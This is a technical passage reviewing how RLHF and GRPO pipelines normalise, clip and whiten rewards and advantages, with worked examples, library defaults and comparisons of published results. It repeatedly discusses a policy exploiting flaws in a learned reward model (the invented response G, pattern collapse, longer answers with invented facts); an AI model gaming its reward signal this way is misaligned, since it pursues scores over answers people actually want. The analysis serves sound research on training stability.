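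$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right).$$

This steadied the training. Early in training the settings were hard to tell apart, but runs with a looser limit changed the policy more and reached higher rewards later on. Zheng and colleagues warn that those higher rewards did not mean better answers in human evaluation.

One of the limits they tried, δ = 0.3, is very tight. If scores are roughly normal, about 76% of them lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean and are clipped to exactly +0.3 or −0.3. The reward is then close to a binary signal of whether a response scored above average.

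The invented batch of eight responses shows how much this removes. Its seven usable scores have a mean of 2.34 and a standard deviation of 2.85:

| Response | Raw score | Normalised | Clipped at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 1.9 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| C | 1.6 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| D | 1.2 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| E | 0.8 | −0.54 | −0.30 |
| F | −0.5 | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| G | 9.0 | 2.34 | 0.30 |

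G, the response that exploits the reward model, loses most of its lead over A but still has the highest reward in the batch. Training therefore still favours responses like G if the policy can produce them, which would explain why even this limit kept the run stable only for a while. With δ = 0.3, the reward, the KL divergence from the reference policy and the other measurements kept rising together. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that pattern collapse would follow if training went on longer.

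An implementation can normalise and clip the advantages instead of the rewards, after GAE and within each minibatch. Zheng and colleagues found that clipping the advantages severely had much the same effect as clipping the rewards, but the right limit was harder to find. They therefore recommend normalising and clipping the rewards, with a fairly loose limit, and controlling the policy by other means.

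### Constraints on the policy lasted longer

With a per-token KL penalty at β = 0.05, the later stages of training looked markedly better than with any score treatment alone, and Zheng and colleagues call the penalty critical to PPO's stability. When they varied β, rewards and departures from the reference policy both rose consistently as the penalty loosened. They contrast their result with Anthropic's earlier finding that a coefficient of 0.001 had no significant effect on training. The two findings may well be compatible, since Zheng and colleagues' coefficient is fifty times as large and the penalties were applied to scores from different reward models.

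An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choice of tokens, could also keep training stable for a long time. But the bonus needed its own clipping threshold, and training failed when that threshold changed by only 10%. Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty instead, since the bonus had no obvious advantage over it.

Changing the ratio clipping range made little difference and, unlike the KL penalty, did not give lasting stability. This fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that ratio clipping was rarely active in RLHF. Zheng and colleagues also tried computing the probability ratio against the reference policy instead of the policy that had sampled the batch. Combined with the KL penalty, this made training even more stable but produced a worse final policy. A very stable run may therefore just be one in which the policy has learned little.

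Training the value function before PPO began also helped, because its advantage estimates were better from the start. Starting the value function from the reward model or from the supervised fine-tuned model made little difference in the end. The benefit of early training agrees with the absorption argument, which needs a value function that has already adapted to the rewards. A developer who sees unstable early updates could try a few hundred steps of value training before concluding that the rewards need clipping.

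### The treatments interfere with one another

Zheng and colleagues also ran combinations of the steps. Operations on the advantages conflicted with clipping of the value function's loss. Two combinations did converge:

- reward scaling together with value clipping
- normalising and clipping both the rewards and the advantages, and nothing else

Their advice is not to mix the treatments freely.

Reward scaling had no effect by itself, but it was part of a combination that worked. A likely explanation is that the value clipping limit is in the units of the reward, so scaling the rewards makes one fixed limit suitable for many reward models. If so, people need to normalise partly because they clip, and they could leave the rewards unscaled if they retuned or removed the limit.

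Zheng and colleagues recommend a recipe called PPO-max, which normalises scores with a running mean and variance, clips them, and adds the KL penalty. It also uses value clipping, gradient clipping, a pre-trained value function, a small store of past responses and an extra loss on pre-training text. Training with PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues kept gradient clipping although they could hardly distinguish runs that used different settings for it.

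### Steadier curves or better answers

PPO-max models produced better answers than the models they started from. On harmful prompts, human judges preferred the English PPO-max model's answers 62% of the time and the supervised fine-tuned model's 5% of the time, and the rest were ties. On helpfulness the figures were 44% and 30%. But these comparisons show the benefit of the whole RLHF stage. Measuring what clipping contributes would require people to compare PPO-max's answers with those from an otherwise identical run without clipping. Zheng and colleagues judged their score treatments by training curves. They acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than final performance, and that stability does not guarantee better results.

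The instability, pattern collapse, looks more like over-optimisation than a numerical problem with gradients too large for the optimiser. Training raised the policy's score from a flawed reward model. Zheng and colleagues had trained their Chinese reward model on only 30,000 comparisons. In the test pairs where it disagreed most with people, it had given the higher score to the longer answer, even though that answer contained invented facts. The collapsed policies also wrote longer answers. If so, clipping helped by limiting what the policy could gain from the reward model's mistakes, and a better reward model, a larger β or an earlier stop might work just as well. Zheng and colleagues argue that the best policy should appear before the collapse.

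It is hard to judge how far the 2023 results apply to later models. Zheng and colleagues did not study the effect of model size, and the need for a tight clip presumably depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward model. The interaction between value clipping and reward scale should still apply, since it follows from the loss function regardless of model size.

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper for a popular training framework, shows how such findings become standard practice. It lists reward normalisation and advantage normalisation among eleven tricks that stabilise PPO, and its example command for a 70-billion-parameter model turns reward normalisation on. With all the tricks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model beat its supervised fine-tuned starting point in 63.5% of GPT-4's comparisons, with a standard error of 3.8 points. That is a good result for the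 tricks together, but it doesn't measure the effect of normalisation alone.

### What the libraries apply in 2026

If PPO needed these steps to work, one would expect every library to apply them by default. The table compares version 0.10.2 of OpenRLHF with version 1.9.0 of TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library. The information comes from OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation.

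| Setting | OpenRLHF | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Score normalisation | Off; a flag turns on a running mean and standard deviation | No option listed |
| Score clipping | −10 to 10 | No option listed |
| Reward whitening | No option listed | Off |
| Advantage whitening | On; a flag removes the division by the standard deviation | On |
| Ratio clipping, ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value clipping | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gradient clipping threshold | Set separately for policy and value function | 1.0 |
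| KL coefficient, β | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| GAE's λ | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The entry for TRL's advantage whitening comes from *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, by Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), who worked from TRL's code. The entry for OpenRLHF's separate gradient thresholds comes from its *Common CLI Options*.

Neither library normalises scores unless the user asks. OpenRLHF's score clip is far looser than a δ of around 0.3 and mainly guards against extreme values. On normalised scores, limits of ±10 would change only scores more than ten standard deviations from the mean. On raw scores, the effect depends on where zero falls on the reward model's scale. For Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward models, the upper limit would lie 2.7 standard deviations above the mean score and the lower one 7.7 below. Response G's raw score of 9.0 would be unchanged.

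Advantage whitening needs λ = 1 to fully cancel a score offset that the value function has not yet learned. OpenRLHF defaults to λ = 1 and TRL to a lower value, so TRL users have more reason to centre the scores beforehand.

TRL's documentation includes a PPO run whose command requests neither reward whitening nor score clipping. Hugging Face trained a one-billion-parameter model for a million episodes (sampled responses) to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised fine-tuned model. The reward model came from Huang and colleagues, who had already centred its scores, so the run doesn't test PPO on arbitrary scores. But it succeeded without rescaling or clipping them, which makes it hard to maintain that PPO always needs these steps.

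The libraries do agree on advantage whitening. verl, another open-source training library, whitens advantages inside the function that computes GAE, but according to a note in its code, it is adapted from TRL's, so the agreement counts for less. A third library, AReaL, divides advantages by the batch's standard deviation by default. According to its *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, the team has long done this, in work ranging from StarCraft to language models, and keeps the setting for backward compatibility, although leaving the division out is recommended in Dr. GRPO, a more recent method. Long use across such different tasks is some evidence that the step is safe, but a default kept for compatibility is little evidence about whether training would fail without it.

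Practitioners have also moved away from the setting in which the tricks arose. TRL's PPO trainer is now in an experimental part of the library. The standard example in OpenRLHF's guide trains on mathematics problems, with a reward function instead of a learned reward model and without a value function. If the reward function returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, there are no outlier scores to clip.

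### A method that does without whitening

Brown and colleagues developed an alternative to PPO, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), that uses neither advantage whitening nor ratio clipping. It replaces PPO's two losses with one. The method defines the value of choosing token $a$ after the text $s$ as

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V_\theta(s),$$

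and trains this quantity by squared error towards a target computed from the sampled responses. Because the policy's own log-probability is part of $Q_\theta$, fitting the values also changes the policy.

KLQ is closer to PPO than it looks. With no discounting, the one-step error in its target is the final score, if the response ends there, plus $V(s_{t+1})$ minus $Q(s_t,a_t)$. Substituting the definition of $Q$ gives exactly PPO's $\delta_t$, including the KL penalty. Adding up these errors with powers of λ gives the usual advantage $\hat A_t$, so the target is $Q_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t) + \hat A_t$. On the first gradient step after sampling, the loss therefore pushes the weights in the direction

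$$\hat A_t\,\big(\beta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_t)\big),$$

apart from a factor of 2. The part that concerns the policy is an ordinary policy gradient, weighted by raw advantages that nobody has whitened.

On later steps, PPO needs ratio clipping to remove the incentive to keep moving a token's probability in the same direction. KLQ's squared error limits this movement itself, because its gradient shrinks as $Q_\theta$ approaches its target and reverses if $Q_\theta$ overshoots. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation would change the policy that KLQ aims for, because $Q_\theta$ uses β to express log-probabilities in units of reward, and the division would rescale the advantages without rescaling $Q_\theta$.

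Brown and colleagues also proved that exact KLQ updates match those of a modified PPO with two penalties, one for departing from the reference policy and one for departing from the previous policy. In the setting they used for their experiments, the second penalty's coefficient is zero, which leaves only the first. Zheng and colleagues found that this constraint, staying close to the reference policy, was the most important.

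Brown and colleagues used KLQ and PPO to train one-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. PPO had its usual whitening, and both methods used default settings that earlier users had tuned for PPO. They reached similar final rewards, with KLQ sometimes slightly behind on the dialogues. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's answers at every KL coefficient tested. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the answers shown to the judge in both orders, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points.

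Learning from a reward model does not generally require advantage whitening, since KLQ, a close relative of PPO, learns about as well without it. PPO itself may still need whitening because it lacks the brake that KLQ's squared error provides, and Brown and colleagues think some form of whitening might improve even KLQ. Their runs also lasted only 75,000 episodes, compared with a million in Hugging Face's test. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the score treatments gave similar results early in training and differed only later, so runs this short could end before any instability appeared.

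## The view that batch and group normalisation change the objective

Critics of batch and group normalisation mostly accept that it stabilises training. They object to computing the mean and standard deviation from the policy's latest responses, whether from the whole batch (whitening) or from the responses to a single prompt (GRPO). The weight on a response then depends on the other responses in the batch or group, and no fixed β or learning rate can correct for this.

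### One outlier reweights the whole batch

In the invented batch of eight, response H has no usable score. This is what standardising does to the others, with and without G, the response that exploits the reward model:

| Response | Raw score | Standardised without G | Standardised with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | +1.26 | +0.02 |
| B | 1.9 | +0.72 | −0.16 |
| C | 1.6 | +0.40 | −0.26 |
| D | 1.2 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
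| E | 0.8 | −0.47 | −0.54 |
| F | −0.5 | −1.87 | −1.00 |
| G | 9.0 | | +2.34 |

Adding G to the batch removes nearly all the weight on A, the best ordinary response. Part of the change comes from the mean, as it would with any group-mean baseline. The rest comes from the standard deviation, which rises from 0.92 to 2.85, so the normalised differences between A and F shrink to about a third of their previous size. Tripling the learning rate would restore those differences in this batch, but the rate would be far too high for the next batch without a response like G.

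Standardising does limit G's own score. Among $n$ responses, no standardised score can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 2.45 here. If the reward model had given G 9,000 points instead of 9, G would get 2.45 and the other six would each get about −0.41, so the differences between good and poor responses among those six would almost disappear. This is one reason to bound an outlier before computing the mean and standard deviation.

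Larger batches reduce the effect of G only while responses like it are rare. If one response in 512 is G and the rest are spread like A to F, A would get +1.17, close to its value without G. But if the policy learns the exploit and a tenth of the batch looks like G, A drops to +0.16 regardless of batch size.

PPO's usual advantage whitening depends on the batch in the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that whitening changes the exact gradient direction but often improves training anyway, and that its statistics are noisy when computed on small minibatches. The change is fairly mild when the batch is large. Subtracting the mean acts as a baseline, and dividing by one standard deviation scales the whole batch's gradient by the same number, so all prompts in the batch keep their relative weights. Batches with widely spread advantages count for less than they would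 without whitening. Whitening also scales small advantages up to the standard size, even late in training, when they may be mostly noise.

### Reward whitening puts a price on length

Whitening the per-token rewards, before the code computes advantages, has a stranger effect. With a batch mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the version in OpenAI's 2019 code, which restores the mean, turns each reward into

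$$r' = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r}{\sigma} + \mu\Big(1 - \frac1\sigma\Big).$$

The last term is the same for every token, and the policy receives it once per token, so the step adds a bonus or penalty for length.

Without the KL penalty, a 50-token response with a final score of 4.5, a value from one of Huang and colleagues' examples, has 49 rewards of 0 and one of 4.5. The mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation is about 0.63. If every response in the batch has these rewards, whitening turns each 0 into about −0.053 and the 4.5 into about 7.1. The 50 rewards still add up to 4.5 because the code restores the mean, but the total is now a score of 7.14 minus a length penalty of 2.64, about 0.053 for each of the 50 tokens.

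A response that earned the same score in 30 tokens would receive a penalty 1.06 smaller. In the reward model's units, that is about 0.67 points, or between a third and a half of the typical spread of scores in Huang and colleagues' larger reward models. If the code left the mean out, the penalty would be 0.143 per token, so restoring the mean reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The sign of the term depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. For responses of about 50 tokens with similar scores, $\sigma$ stays below 1 unless the scores exceed about 7 in magnitude. When $\sigma$ is below 1, whitening penalises length if the average reward is positive and rewards it if the average is negative. Centring the scores, as Huang and colleagues did, may not fix the sign for a whole run. In two of their published examples, a 6.9B reward model scores the supervised fine-tuned model's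 summaries at −3.4 and −4.0, and the PPO model's at 2.9 and 1.3. If those scores are typical, whitening would have favoured longer summaries early in training and shorter ones later.

A value function cannot cancel this term, because the length depends on the policy's own choices. Suppose the policy is equally likely to end its response at some token or to write 20 more. Continuing lowers the return by 20 × 0.053, or 1.06. The value function can at best predict the average of the two outcomes, −0.53, so ending gets an advantage of +0.53 and continuing gets −0.53, even if the value function is perfectly trained. By contrast, a constant subtracted from the final score distorts the choice only until the value function learns to predict it.

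Advantage whitening also subtracts a constant at every token, but only after the code has summed the rewards. The constant then acts as a baseline, so its average effect on the gradient is zero. If the code subtracts the constant before summing the rewards, it becomes part of the return.

The length term did no harm in the setting where OpenAI first used reward whitening. According to Huang and colleagues' reconstruction of the 2019 code, the code sampled exactly 24 tokens per response for the stylistic tasks and continued past any EOS token. The length term was therefore the same for every response, and a value function could learn it from token position alone. The term can cause problems when people reuse whitening for responses of different lengths.

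Whether whitening penalises length depends on how the code treats padding, which fills shorter responses out to the width of the array. Suppose a response receives a reward of 4.5 over 30 tokens, the array is 53 wide and the rest of the batch is similar. If the code computes its statistics on real tokens only, the penalty is 0.036 per token. If it includes the padding as zeros and then masks the padded positions, the penalty rises to 0.054. If it leaves the whitened padding in place and sums over that too, every response is penalised for 53 positions, so the penalty no longer depends on length. The whitening function that Huang and colleagues print takes the mean and variance of whatever array it receives, with no mask for padding, so one has to read the surrounding code in each library to know which case applies.

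### A test of reward whitening on summaries

Huang and colleagues trained their summarising models with and without reward whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. When they compared summaries of similar length, the two versions performed about equally well. The length-matched comparison in their main text uses one seed of the 6.9B model.

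The length penalty would explain this pattern, since average scores were probably positive for much of the run. But Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation, and another also fits. Whitening scaled up the final score, from 4.5 to 7.1 in the example, while the value clipping limit stayed at 0.2. The value function would then have lagged further behind a rising score, and at λ = 0.95 such a lag encourages the policy to end responses early.

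An experiment that divides the rewards by $\sigma$ without subtracting a mean could separate the two, because it keeps the magnification but has no length term. If summaries still came out shorter, the length term would not be the main cause. Logging $\mu(1-1/\sigma)$ for each batch would also help, because summary length should respond when this quantity changes sign.

It is also unclear whether the whitened models were worse. GPT-3.5's preference for the PPO models rose with summary length, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether longer summaries were better or the judge was biased towards length. Someone who wants short summaries might welcome the side effect, although an explicit length penalty would be easier to control.

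### Dividing by the spread of each group

Group normalisation has drawn more criticism than batch whitening, because each prompt gets its own divisor. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation creates a "question-level difficulty bias". Rewards have a small standard deviation on questions the policy nearly always gets right or wrong, so the division raises the weight of those questions relative to questions of medium difficulty. They contrast this with ordinary advantage normalisation, which uses one divisor for the whole batch.

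The size of the effect is easy to work out for a group of eight answers, each with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Each cell gives the advantage of a correct answer, then that of a wrong one:

| Correct answers | No division | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 / −0.13 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 7.00 / −1.00 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 3.00 / −1.00 |
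| 4 of 8 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.13 / −0.88 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.14 / −1.00 |

Some accounts overstate the bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, concludes from a group that splits 7–1 that GRPO gives the most weight to nearly decided prompts and very little to contested ones. But the absolute advantages in the table sum to 5.3 for the 7–1 group and 8 for the 4–4 group. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the sums are 1.75 and 4, so the division raises the 7–1 group's weight from 44% to 66% of the 4–4 group's. The one odd answer in the 7–1 group does get more weight than any answer in the 4–4 group, but this is also true without the division.

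With large groups, we can say exactly which objective the division produces. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. With the mean subtracted and no division, the expected gradient is $\nabla_\theta p$. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division changes the gradient to

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

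*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this result to argue that the difficulty bias is no accident. GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the questions instead of the average of $p$. A small increase in $p$ counts twice as much as in the undivided objective when $p$ is 0.5, and about ten times as much when $p$ is 0.01. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every question, but they weight questions differently during training. The final model can therefore differ if training stops early or if improving on some questions makes the policy worse on others.

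Dividing by the group's mean reward gives another objective. The gradient becomes $\nabla_\theta p/p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$, so only hard questions gain weight. If one answer in eight is correct, that answer gets an advantage of 7. The method makes sense only for rewards with a true zero. With a learned reward model, the group mean can be negative, which would reverse the sign of every advantage, or close to zero, which would make the advantages enormous.

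Dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ also changes the strength of the KL penalty, at least in GRPO's original form, which puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. The effective coefficient for a prompt becomes $\beta\sigma$, so for a given gain in reward, the policy can drift furthest from the reference policy on prompts whose responses have almost identical scores.

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, a corrected method that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They report that it stopped wrong answers from growing longer while preserving reasoning performance, and that a 7B model trained with it scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. These results are weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length.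 Dividing by length penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, which more directly explains why wrong answers grew longer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) counts the removal of the KL penalty as a further change.

### A single spread for the whole batch

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, keep the division but use the standard deviation of the whole batch. The simpler version of their method needs only one response per prompt. It subtracts the KL penalty from the score, then whitens across the batch. The other version, for several responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean first:

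$$A'_i = R_i - \bar R_{\text{group}}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A'_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A') + \varepsilon}.$$

Every prompt then has the same divisor, and with a thousand or more responses, no single response changes it much. This removes the difficulty bias while keeping the size of the updates steady.

Hu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by the standard deviation biases the estimate, because a response's own reward affects the standard deviation; that advantages explode when the standard deviation approaches zero; and that the policy overfits by learning to beat its own other answers to the same prompt. The bias is real. In a group of two responses with different rewards, for instance, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however large the difference between the rewards. The claim about explosions needs qualifying, because an advantage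 in a group of eight cannot exceed 2.65 if the code divides by $n$ when it computes the variance. Dividing by a very small standard deviation can still hugely magnify a small difference between rewards.

Their experiments gave these results, as percentages except for the chat scores:

| Test | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3 8B (score) | 46.7 | 46.8 | RLOO 44.6, ReMax 45.1 |
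| Logic puzzles (average) | 62.1 | 55.7 | |
| AIME 2024, trained on MATH problems | 21.0 | 19.0 | |
| AMC 2023, same training | 60.5 | 59.2 | |
| MATH-500, same training | 72.0 | 73.0 | |
| Mathematics with Python tools, 7B | 24.1 | 22.6 | PPO 21.9 |

The chat test is the closest to ordinary RLHF. The reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons, and the policy on 20,000 prompts. REINFORCE++ used one response per prompt, and GRPO and RLOO used four. REINFORCE++ tied with GRPO and kept a much lower KL divergence. RLOO, which does not divide by the group's spread, came last, behind GRPO, which does. This suggests that the division did no serious damage here.

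REINFORCE++ does better on most of the reasoning tests, but the margin is small except on the logic puzzles. In the tool-use test, Hu and colleagues used the version with a group-mean baseline and also changed how they estimated the KL penalty, so the gain of 1.5 points may not come from the divisor alone.

They report a far larger difference from an experiment designed to provoke overfitting, in which they trained on only 30 questions from the 2024 AIME and tested on the 2025 AIME. GRPO reached 95% on the training questions and 0% on the new ones. REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%, and it solved 40% of the new questions at least once in 16 attempts. These last two figures are barely compatible. An average success rate of 2.5% over 16 attempts is 0.4 correct answers per question, so 40% of the questions could be solved only if none was solved more than once. It would be unwise to rely on this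 result until someone repeats it.

Hu and colleagues also advise using rewards of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 in the simpler version. Batch whitening cancels any shift or rescaling of the complete reward, so this choice can matter only because the KL penalty is already part of the reward. The change doubles the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which has the same effect as halving β.

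Another criticism of group estimates applies whether or not advantages are divided by the standard deviation. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers training that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer. Suppose the policy solves a question 5% of the time and answers it eight times per group. Only about a third of the groups are kept, and their average success rate is about 15%. The baseline in these groups is therefore too high, and a correct answer to a hard question gets too little credit. The paper shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. The error matters less for methods that only subtract the mean, because the discarded groups would have had advantages of zero anyway, so leaving them out does not change the sum of the gradients.

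### Two independent comparisons

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared normalisation methods within one codebase. They trained 4B and 8B Qwen3 models, starting from both base and post-trained versions, on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight responses each, and they tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. They found that not dividing by the standard deviation made training more stable and effective when the rewards were highly concentrated, as on the easy set. They recommend subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, as in REINFORCE++. This normalisation, combined with averaging the loss over all tokens, outperformed GRPO and its later variant DAPO.

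That is useful support for a single batch-wide divisor, but *REINFORCE++* goes too far in listing *Tricks or Traps?* as third-party validation, because Jian Hu is first author of the former and co-wrote the latter. *REINFORCE++* also cites a second large comparison, ScaleRL, and reports that it found normalisation across the batch "slightly superior" to normalisation within each prompt.

*Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral AI's reasoning model, found no such benefit. Mistral tried GRPO with minibatch normalisation, group normalisation and no normalisation. The choice did not significantly affect evaluation results or how fast response length grew during training. Mistral chose minibatch normalisation because of the concern about difficulty bias.

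The null result is plausible when rewards are either 0 or 1. In a group of eight, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33 and the largest is 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. In a group of 64, the factor can reach 4. The choice of divisor therefore probably matters little for developers who use small groups and these rewards.

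### When small differences become large ones

A learned reward model removes that limit, because it can give two responses almost the same score. Suppose the scores differ by 0.01 in one pair of responses and by 3 in another. If the reward model is well calibrated, people would prefer the higher-scoring response about 50.2% of the time in the first pair and 95% in the second. With two responses per prompt, GRPO gives both pairs the same advantages, +1 and −1. The case against dividing by the group's standard deviation is therefore stronger in ordinary RLHF than in the mathematics experiments that started the dispute.

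Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, give an example of how much small changes can matter. They wanted a 1.5B reasoning model to write less without losing accuracy, so they reduced the length penalty on some kinds of reasoning step and increased it on repeated sentences. A token in a correct response starts with a reward of 1.1 and loses up to 0.1 if the length penalty applies. Their method changes this penalty by at most 10%, so the raw reward changes by at most about 0.01. The code then standardises the rewards at each token position across four responses to the same prompt.

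Suppose all four responses are correct and fill 40%, 50%, 50% and 60% of the padded width. Suppose too that the method cuts the penalty on the longest one by a tenth at some position:

| Response | Raw reward before | Advantage before | Raw reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.060 | +1.22 | 1.060 | +1.42 |
| 50% | 1.050 | 0.00 | 1.050 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 1.050 | 0.00 | 1.050 | −0.25 |
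| 60% | 1.040 | −1.22 | 1.046 | −0.92 |

Changing one raw reward by 0.006 moves all four advantages by 0.2 to 0.3. If the first response were wrong and had a reward of 0, the same change would move the longest response's advantage by less than 0.01. Chen and colleagues filter some groups out before training, so one would have to log the groups' standard deviations to know how often such a small change has a large effect.

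Padding also affects the advantages. The code fills the positions after the end of a correct response with the full reward of 1.1, includes them in the mean and standard deviation, and masks them only afterwards. Suppose three correct responses have ended and a fourth, also correct, is still going. At a position where the length penalty applies, the fourth response gets an advantage of about −1.5, the lowest possible in a group of four, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.001.

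Across five pairs of training runs, the method cut the average response length from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, with accuracy unchanged at 62%. A control run that only penalised repetition produced almost no reduction, so adjusting the penalty by type of step evidently helped shorten responses. But Chen and colleagues did not test the normalisation separately. They point out that changing one response's reward can alter the advantages of others whose rewards stayed the same.

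### Normalising several rewards

Many developers now combine several rewards, such as rewards for correctness, format and length. They can add the rewards and then normalise the total, or normalise each reward before adding them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a recipe that standardises each reward, adds the results and then standardises the sum.

Normalising each reward separately is meant to stop one with a wide spread from dominating the total. If reward-model scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a 0-or-1 format reward has one of 0.5, the scores contribute 16 times as much variance to the total. Adding rewards before normalising can also hide differences. If correctness and format are each scored 0 or 1, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both total 1.

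Separate normalisation has its own cost, which a group of eight answers makes clear. Three are correct and well formatted, one is correct but badly formatted, and four are wrong but well formatted:

| Answer | Raw total | Total normalised once | Each reward normalised, then the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format (3) | 2 | +1.29 | +1.24 |
| Correct, bad format (1) | 1 | −0.77 | −1.48 |
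| Wrong, good format (4) | 1 | −0.77 | −0.56 |

Separate normalisation distinguishes the last two kinds of answer, but it discourages the badly formatted correct answer more than twice as strongly as the wrong ones. Seven of the eight answers already have the right format, so the format reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies differences in format. This is the same difficulty bias, but between rewards instead of between questions, and it grows as the policy gets closer to mastering one of the rewards. A developer who wants correctness to matter at least as much as format could avoid this by dividing each reward by a fixed spread measured before training.

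## The view that the reward should be reshaped on purpose

Batch and group normalisation change the objective as a side effect. Other researchers change it deliberately by applying a fixed nonlinear function to each raw score. A reward model learns how likely people are to prefer one response to another, and they argue that how strongly training should push the policy towards the preferred response is a separate question. Training on raw scores also determines the strength of that push, perhaps badly.

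Suppose one policy always writes responses that score 2, while another writes responses that score 0 or 9 with equal probability. Their averages are 2 and 4.5, so training on raw scores favours the second policy. If the code clips scores at 3, the second policy's average falls to 1.5 and training favours the first. Shifting the scores or multiplying them by a positive constant cannot reverse the order, because the average of $g\,r+b$ is $g$ times the average of $r$, plus $b$. So the argument that other settings can absorb a transformation applies only to transformations of this form.

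The slope of the curve also changes how strong the KL penalty is relative to the reward. If a prompt's responses all score close to $s$, a curve $f$ multiplies the differences between them by about $f'(s)$, which has the same effect as using raw scores with a KL coefficient of $\beta/f'(s)$. Using a curve that flattens at the top is therefore like raising $\beta$ as the policy's scores improve.

Capping scores at 5 changes the standardised scores of the seven usable responses in the invented batch. The score of G, which exploits the reward model, drops from 9 to 5. A's raw score stays at 2.4, but its standardised score rises from +0.02 to +0.40. B's standardised score changes sign, from −0.16 to +0.08. G still has the highest standardised score, at +2.05.

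### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a curve from a definition of what RLHF should achieve. They call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response to the same prompt. The trained model should then write what the reference policy would write if we kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, that means

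$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta},$$

where the exponent is 1 in the literal version of the goal, and a smaller β strengthens the preference for good responses. The best policy under the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, so the two match if $\tilde r = \log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. According to the reward model, the probability that people prefer a response to the reference is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response's score. The transformed score is therefore

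$$\tilde r = \log \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The slope of this curve is close to 1 far below the reference score, exactly ½ at the reference and about 0.05 three points above it. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and a second response 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, optimising raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, whereas optimising the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01. With β = 0.05, the factors are about 10²⁰ and 1.2. Few people would notice the difference between these responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can detect it reliably.

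For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores. They wanted a reference that was good but that the model could achieve.

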